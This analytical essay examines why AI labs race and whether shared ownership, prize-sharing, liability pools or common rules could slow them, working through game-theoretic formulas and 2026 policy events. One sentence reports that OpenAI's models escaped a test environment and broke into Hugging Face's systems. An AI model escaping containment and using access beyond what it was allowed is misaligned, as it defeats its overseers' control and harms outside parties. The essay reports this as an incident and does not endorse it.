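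The limit on information may matter more than the request. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason for the limit, since an investor who advised both OpenAI and a rival could pass one's plans to the other. But an investor who wanted to restrain the labs would need to know how close each was to a dangerous model and whether either was cutting corners. In the study of drug start-ups, the venture firms that stopped funding the weaker project could use inside information to compare the two. OpenAI's condition lets investors own passive stakes in several labs and profit whichever one wins, but makes it harder for them to restrain the labs.

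### What OpenAI's founders wrote about money

The best evidence about founders' motives comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk, an early donor, accused them of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Brockman's private notes from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions." By the trial in May 2026, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

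Brockman disputed Musk's interpretation. He testified that the founders had by then realised they needed a for-profit company to support the mission, the Miami Herald reports. OpenAI accuses Musk of quoting the journal selectively (*The truth Elon left out*, 2026). The journal shows that Brockman wanted to be rich. It is weaker evidence about why OpenAI raced, because a founder with no interest in money would also have needed billions of dollars for computing and could hardly have raised it all from donors.

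Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were more revealing in an email to Musk and Altman during the same negotiation. In the text published by Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away "drive our decisions". They said they had not pushed for more control because they thought their equity was good enough. They were admitting a mistake to colleagues, with no lawsuit in view, which makes the email more believable than anything said at the trial.

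The same email suggests that Musk and Altman wanted something other than money. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the writers telling Musk that "absolute control is extremely important to you", though he had said otherwise. They also asked why Altman cared so much about becoming chief executive, and how this related to his political goals. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the equity as well as control, so his desire for control is hard to separate from a desire for money.

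Some of the founders wanted to beat a rival before they had shares that could gain from it. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's lawyer said at the trial that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google, though a defendant's lawyer had good reason to say so.

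The jury didn't settle any of this. It decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

### How much racing can money explain?

The founder in the first example would have $100 billion after losing the race and $1.1 trillion after winning it. The payoff formula therefore counts winning as eleven times as good as losing. Few people would agree, since $100 billion already buys nearly anything a person could want. A catastrophe would probably also kill the founder.

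Call g the value of winning, as a fraction of everything that a catastrophe would take from a founder who hadn't won, including the founder's life. With p, Δp and Δq as before, speeding up is worthwhile if

(1 − Δq) · (1 + g(p + Δp)) > 1 + gp

If the founder cares only about money, g is 10 and they accept up to 10.3 percentage points of added risk, as before. If an extra trillion dollars would make their life only 1% better, g is 0.01 and the limit falls to about 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000. To accept the one percentage point of risk in the example, they would need a g of at least 0.22, which means valuing the extra trillion at more than a fifth of everything else they have, including being alive.

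This makes money a poor explanation for why a founder would speed up if they think doing so adds a percentage point to the risk. Money is still a reasonable explanation if the founder thinks the risk is negligible or that rivals will create nearly all of it anyway. Wanting to win may make either belief easier to hold.

Power and fame add to g in the same way as money, and they may not lose their appeal as quickly. A founder who is too rich to care about another billion dollars can still want to build the first superintelligence. If so, diversifying would not be enough to stop them. Suppose they exchanged their shares for equal stakes in all three labs, so that they would be equally rich whichever won. They would still speed up if the credit and power of being first were worth more to them than 22% of what they would lose in a catastrophe.

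Sam Altman's case is a partial test of whether money is the reason. In 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later acknowledged a small indirect interest through an investment fund. He still led the company whose ChatGPT set off the commercial race. But his colleagues, employees and investors did have large financial stakes, so the case doesn't show how a lab would behave if nobody in it stood to get rich.

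### Believing that your own lab is safer

A founder might also race out of fear of what a less careful rival would build. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and adds it to the model in which two players can each deploy AGI. As before, AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. The follower now gets nothing. The player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with the lower probability π_rival. Leading and following are then worth

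L = π_self · V − (1 − π_self) · D − I

F = −(1 − π_rival) · D

The cost of catastrophe no longer cancels out, because the player thinks it is more likely if the rival leads. Subtracting F from L gives

L − F = π_self · V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium, the extra value of going first that comes purely from believing the rival is more dangerous. It lowers the value of AGI at which the player rushes to deploy to

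(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a catastrophe costs each player $20 trillion, and a player's own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If the player thinks its rival's AGI is equally safe, it rushes to deploy once AGI is worth $1.25 trillion. If it thinks the rival's is 2 percentage points less safe, the premium is $400 billion and the threshold falls to $750 billion. If the gap is 5 points, the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy even an AGI that earned nothing.

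A worse catastrophe now makes the race more intense, whereas in Tan's original model it had no effect. In the example with a 2-point gap, doubling the cost of catastrophe to $40 trillion lowers the threshold from $750 billion to $250 billion. The people most worried about AI may therefore be in the greatest hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors.

Both players can believe the other is less safe, but at most one can be right. If each thinks the other is 2 points less safe, both rush at $750 billion, and neither would call the resulting deployment careful. Tan's examples are the leaders of three labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described American-led AGI as a defence against authoritarian governments. Each of these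 public justifications also suits the speaker's company.

Shared ownership would not remove this motive and could strengthen it. Tan doesn't consider shared owners, but the model is easy to extend. An investor with equal stakes in both players bears the cost of a catastrophe twice, and compares one lab leading with the other leading. The difference is

(π_self − π_rival) · (V + 2D)

The part that comes from the catastrophe is twice as large for an investor like this as for an owner of one lab. If the investor believes Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, they have a strong reason to want Anthropic ahead and might push it to go faster.

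A lab that raced only for safety should be willing to stop once a rival was at least as careful. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and in 2026 it was still competing hard with Anthropic.

### Fear of China

American officials and executives often say that slowing down would let China win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

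This worry could influence a diversified American investor as much as a founder, since neither is likely to own a Chinese lab. It also resembles a saviour premium, with a country as the less trusted rival.

Fear of China does little to explain why American labs race one another. If it were the main motive, OpenAI would be nearly as happy for Anthropic to build AGI first as to do so itself, and the two could pool their researchers and chips. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, blamed a race between those two companies.

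### Comparing the labs

If owners' financial stakes decided how fast labs went, labs with more diversified owners should go slower. Alphabet's owners are more diversified than xAI's, but Google is still racing.

The theory doesn't clearly predict that Google would hold back, so this is less of a problem for it than it seems. In Gan's model, Google's stakes in rival labs barely lower its hurdle. If AI made up only 30% of the wealth of Google's owners, the hurdle would drop by about 70%, but by much less if losing the race would also ruin Google's search business. Musk is diversified too, with a large stake in the carmaker Tesla and a rocket business inside SpaceX. The two sets of owners may have more similar incentives than their shareholdings suggest.

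Safety grades don't settle the matter either. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The three lowest grades went to the labs that one or two founders controlled through their votes. If grades were unrelated to control, those three labs would still have come last one time in ten, so luck could explain the pattern.

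The pattern also reverses if we look at money instead of votes. The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders own a company that only does AI, yet their labs scored better than Google's. Other differences could easily explain the grades. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and a lab can raise its grade by publishing policies without slowing down. Five companies are too few to separate these causes.

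### What the labs said in 2026

By July 2026 the heads of three leading labs had each called for an outside body to test frontier models and restrict the most dangerous ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like America's aviation regulator, that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Altman wanted an international forum like the UN's nuclear agency.

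Later that month, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. They included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals and nobody could verify that the others had slowed too.

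In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reports that the labs increasingly feel they can't safely slow the race by themselves.

We would expect these statements from the founder in the first example, who would gain if all three labs held back but lose by holding back alone. Someone with no shares who distrusted the other labs would say the same, so the statements are weak evidence of motive. They are also easy to make. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect the leading labs from new competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly supporting regulation while paying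 lobbyists to fight it, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state bills that would require outside audits.

A lab can slow down on its own, at least briefly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development without any agreement from its rivals.

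A longer pause would cost more, but probably not enough to change a founder's life. In Gan's baseline, a lab that delays by a month on its own loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff. For an Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion of stock, that is about $550 million, which would leave more than $19 billion. The company could absorb a pause less easily, because it could lose the customers and investors it needs to pay for the computing it has ordered. A founder who cares little about personal wealth could still refuse to slow down, for fear that the company would go bankrupt and someone they trust less would take the lead.

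## Could giving the labs' owners a share in each other's success slow the race?

If founders race partly because they own one lab and nothing of its rivals, giving them a financial stake in the rivals too could weaken their financial reason to hurry. They could hold shares in the other labs, have a claim on the winner's profits, or be liable for part of the cost if another lab's AI does serious damage. None of these would do much to restrain a founder who mainly wants to be first or who distrusts the other labs.

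### Swapping shares

Suppose each of three labs gives 20% of its stock to each of the other two. If one lab then becomes more valuable, each rival gains a fifth of that increase plus a fifth of the other rival's increase, which works out to a quarter of the first lab's increase. Every share in every lab, including the founders' shares, therefore has a λ of 0.25. In the version of Gan's model with shared owners, that λ cuts the hurdle from 8.25% to 4.25% a month and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 47%.

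Suppose instead that diversified funds buy the same 40% of each lab from its smaller shareholders. The funds have a λ of 1, but the founders own what they owned before. If the founders hold most of the votes, the hurdle stays at 8.25%. A stake in a rival slows a lab only if the people who decide the lab's speed hold that stake, either directly or through the lab.

A swap also needs nearly all the leading labs to take part. If only two of the three exchange 20% stakes, each has a λ of 0.2 toward its partner and zero toward the third lab, for an average of 0.1. Their hurdles fall to 6.25%, and the third lab's hurdle doesn't change.

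A founder could also diversify without the others. An Anthropic co-founder who exchanged half of their $20 billion in stock for OpenAI shares would own about 0.9% of Anthropic and 0.8% of OpenAI. The founder's λ, averaged over Anthropic's four American rivals, would rise to about 0.2, compared with 0.003 if the co-founders fulfilled their pledge to give away 80% of their stock.

The main obstacle is that a lab that expects to win has the least reason to swap stock with its rivals. The labs could address this by exchanging stock of equal market value instead of equal percentages. At late-2026 valuations, $250 billion buys 20% of OpenAI or about 17% of Anthropic, and if those prices reflect the labs' real chances, neither side loses on average. But founders who believe the market undervalues their lab, as many probably do, would still refuse. A swap is therefore easier to arrange early, before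 any lab has a clear lead.

### Giving shares to the public

A lab could also pledge some of its shares to a public fund, so that citizens get part of the profits from AI. This would spread the money more widely but have almost no effect on λ. If every lab issued enough new shares for the fund to own 5% of it, a founder's stake in their own lab and any stakes they held in rivals would all shrink by a twentieth, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The founder in the first example would accept 10.2 percentage points of added risk instead of 10.3.

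The fund itself would have a λ of 1 if every lab gave it the same percentage. If only one lab contributed, the fund would become another concentrated owner. A government running the fund would then have a financial reason to want that lab to beat the others, which would be a conflict of interest if it also regulated them.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes opening ownership much more widely. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors everywhere could buy their shares. Foreign governments could invest too, even rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them.

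Bostrom favors wide ownership mainly because it would make powerful people around the world want to protect the company's property rights. He adds that wide ownership may make rival countries a little less willing to race. The size of this effect depends on who buys the shares. If Chinese investors owned a Chinese lab outright and 20% of the American company, their λ toward the American company would be 0.2. The American owners' λ toward the Chinese lab would remain zero unless China opened its labs to foreign investors.

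One objection is that the plan would spread profits much more widely than control. One of Bostrom's examples has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other "key parties". If they held 1% of all shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, they would have 91% of the votes. The plan would also reward the existing owners, who could sell shares to the whole world with a government promise against expropriation.

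Bostrom says that the vote numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. He responds to the fairness concern by comparing worldwide share ownership with a project run by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts the government project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

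That fairly answers the question of who gets the money, but not the objection about control. As Bostrom notes, the present system already resembles his plan. When SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026, the public could buy into two more frontier labs, but Musk and Anthropic's founders kept control of the votes. The listings gave millions of people a stake in those labs without any say in how fast they go.

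Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. A single company would end the race inside the United States regardless of who owned it. It would also be a monopoly, but he suggests the government could waive antitrust law to allow it.

### Sharing the prize by contract

Labs could agree in advance that whoever wins will pay the others. Tan works out how much the winner would have to pay. In Tan's two-player game, the players rush to deploy once the value of AGI, V, reaches

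V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Here I is the cost of deployment, S the follower's share and π the chance that the AGI is safe. A planner who cared about both players would add their payoffs together. If a catastrophe costs each player D, the total is πV − 2(1 − π)D − I, since both would suffer the catastrophe but only one pays for deployment. The planner would therefore wait until V reached

V_social = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

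Prize-sharing works if it delays the rush until that point. Setting the two values equal and cancelling π gives

I = (1 − 2S)(I + 2(1 − π)D)

and solving for S gives the share that the follower needs:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the earlier example, deployment costs $1 trillion and each player has a 20% chance of losing $20 trillion, so (1 − π)D is $4 trillion and S* is 4/9, or about 44%. If the follower gets that share, the players wait until AGI is worth $11.25 trillion, whereas with a 10% share they rushed to deploy at about $1.6 trillion. At the higher value, leading and following are both worth zero, so nobody deploys at an expected loss just to stay ahead.

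The required share grows with the danger. If the catastrophe costs $40 trillion, S* rises to 47%, and it approaches half as the cost grows. If the AGI has a 98% chance of being safe, with the other figures unchanged, a 22% share is enough. Nobody knows π or D, so Tan suggests setting the share too high rather than too low, because the world can recover from a late deployment but perhaps not from an early one. With a share of nearly half, though, the follower collects almost as much as the leader without paying to deploy, so each lab would prefer the other to go first.

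A share swap couldn't replace this contract, because partial ownership of a rival leaves V_P unchanged.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Each lab that signs would promise to give a large part of any extremely large future profits to charity instead of to rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a team if another team wins.

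Let t be the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. Let d measure how little the teams value the donations, from 0 if a donated dollar is as good as a dollar of their own to 1 if it is worthless to them. The teams then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − t) / (1 − td)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI was at most 30% likely to be safe. If both teams pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the leader can raise its safety level to 48%. The leader gives away half of its winnings but is much more likely to survive to collect the rest, so its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The follower's expected payoff rises from zero to 0.14.

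If d is 1, the enmity doesn't change. A donation that the owners don't care about acts as a tax on the winner, which has no effect on safety in this model. So the clause works best if the money goes to causes that all the labs' owners value, or to the rivals themselves.

Bova and colleagues find that signing the clause benefits firms in a wide range of cases, and more often when the competition is more dangerous. Firms also rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable the others are. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, to stop firms from waiting for others to sign first.

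These results have two weaknesses. First, when teams are evenly matched, any remaining enmity still drives safety to zero, so only a pledge of the whole windfall guarantees safety however close the race is. Second, Bova and colleagues thought firms might accept even that because a windfall still seemed remote in 2021. It no longer seems remote, since investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each, and signing would now cost their owners far more.

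OpenAI set up a similar arrangement in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its charity. It removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring. Labs can likewise drop a promise to share the gains from transformative AI as they get closer to building it, and a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts could break the promise afterwards.

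### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter addresses the last stage of the race more directly. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

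If rivals believed this promise, it could slow the race more than a share in the prize would. In the modified version of Tan's game, a leader with no stake in its rival deploys at a loss only if it thinks the rival is at least 58% likely to deploy if it doesn't. A leader who trusted OpenAI to stop would put that chance much lower and could wait.

The charter gives OpenAI's owners no financial reason to keep its promise to stop competing. Suppose a rival is close to AGI and OpenAI has a 30% chance of overtaking it to win a $10 trillion prize. Stopping would cost OpenAI's owners $3 trillion on average. If OpenAI owned 20% of the rival, it would recover $600 billion of that because the rival would be more likely to win. With a claim on 44% of the prize, OpenAI would recover about $1.3 trillion, and the lower risk of catastrophe might justify the remaining loss.

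By late 2026 OpenAI showed no sign of stopping. It launched a range of new products on September 29 and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but delaying a listing is very different from helping a competitor.

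### Sharing the losses

Labs could share the cost of a disaster instead of sharing the prize. Under shared residual liability, the lab that causes the disaster pays first, and its rivals pay whatever it can't afford. American nuclear power companies already have a similar arrangement. If damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance, the operators of all the others must contribute.

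Suppose three labs can each pay up to $1 trillion, and one of them has a 5% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. If the damage occurred, that lab would pay $1 trillion and the other two would owe $500 billion each, so each of the two faces an expected cost of $25 billion. Better testing that halved the risk would save each of them an expected $12.5 billion, so they have a reason to inspect the lab's work, share safety methods with it and complain if it skips precautions.

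However, the dangerous lab itself owes no more than before, so the scheme slows that lab only if its rivals can put pressure on it, which they could do by charging riskier labs more to belong to the pool. The scheme also fails in the worst case, because no lab would be left to pay after a catastrophe that destroyed them all.

Tan tries to avoid this problem by collecting the money beforehand. A lab would have to put up a deposit before deploying AGI and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Tan calculates that if the follower gets none of the prize, the deposit must be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player, or $40 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much and suggests using the rule for severe but survivable disasters.

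Tan's formula requires a larger deposit than necessary because it assumes the lab loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance here. Tan's description of the scheme implies that a lab would be certain to lose the deposit if it deployed without a certificate. In that case $8 trillion would be enough, which is still about three times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. A more realistic deposit of $1 trillion would help a little, lowering the share of the prize that the follower needs from 44% to 39%.

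In Gan's model, removing the contest for the prize reduced the danger more than making each lab count all the danger that its own research adds. Real contracts to share the prize or the losses would achieve only part of these reductions, but the comparison suggests that sharing the prize would help more when the danger is as high as Gan's baseline assumes. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, Gan finds that making labs count the danger they add reduces it more.

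### Higher prices and antitrust law

The same stakes that make a lab slow down for its rivals also make it reluctant to take their customers. In the law firm example, the leader could charge at most $25 because the second lab would sell at its cost of $5. If the second lab has a λ of 0.25 toward the leader, it would rather let the leader have the customer than sell for less than about $12. The leader can then charge about $32, or $45 if λ is 0.5.

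An ordinary share swap would give the labs less reason to compete for today's customers as well as less reason to race to transformative AI. A contract that shared only enormous profits could avoid most of the first effect. If the labs agreed to divide annual profits above, say, $1 trillion each, they would have as much reason as before to compete for today's customers but less reason to race.

American law restricts agreements between competitors and the stakes they can hold in each other. The Clayton Act forbids a company from buying shares in another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but labs that swapped shares to change each other's behaviour could hardly claim that exemption. The treatment of stakes in AI labs is still unsettled. In 2024 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI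 companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped the request in March 2025.

An agreement to slow down could break the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement harmed paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public calls for a slowdown are weak evidence of a secret agreement, but the case shows that labs risk being sued if they discuss one.

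AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

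The labs may not need a broad antitrust exemption for most safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give them more room than the debate suggests. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which certain joint ventures and standard-setting projects get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. It is less clear whether this would protect an agreement on speed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors this question in November, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

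It is reasonable to be suspicious of the labs, since a cartel would be worth trillions to them. But an agreement that limited only research on more capable models would leave each lab free to cut its prices. It would also free more computing power for customers, which should push prices down. Regulators could therefore allow agreements on the pace of research while still forbidding agreements on prices or on how much computing each lab sells.

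### The White House accord and a common rule

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or founders of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company agreed to put internal controls on its models, have a team make sure the controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

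The accord doesn't limit how fast the labs go or give anyone a stake in a rival, so Gan finds that it leaves each lab's reason to speed up essentially unchanged. Better audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but labs in the model respond to extra safety by racing harder. If every lab raised safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, each would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

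A binding common rule would limit the fraction of computing power that each lab spends on making its models more capable. The table compares this rule with the other remedies in Gan's three-lab baseline. The figure for swapped shares comes from adding shared owners to Gan's model.

| Remedy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One lab cuts capability research to 5% of its computing power | 65% |
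| Every lab spends 25% on safety, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| All three labs swap 20% stakes | about 47% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 47% |
| Common rule of 5% for every lab | 40% |
| Common rule at the pace best for the labs together | 6% |
| The best common rule, with 25% spent on safety | 4% |

Swapping 20% stakes does about as well as a common rule that can delay AI by up to a year. To match the best common rule, the labs' owners would need a λ of 1, in effect a financial merger of the labs. The swap's result also assumes that founders respond to money, whereas a legal limit would apply equally to founders who want fame, distrust every other lab, or have sold all their shares.

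The rule is hard to enforce. If the other labs obey, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning, and it may be able to disguise capability research as something else. Shared ownership would make cheating less attractive because, with a λ of 0.25, an owner gains a quarter less from taking the prize from a rival.

Inspections alone could make the race more dangerous once a lab nears AGI. Tan argues that good monitoring reduces the pressure to race while every lab is far from AGI, since each can see that the others aren't about to deploy. But once monitoring shows that one lab is close, a trailing lab may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that the lab in second place has something to lose by rushing.
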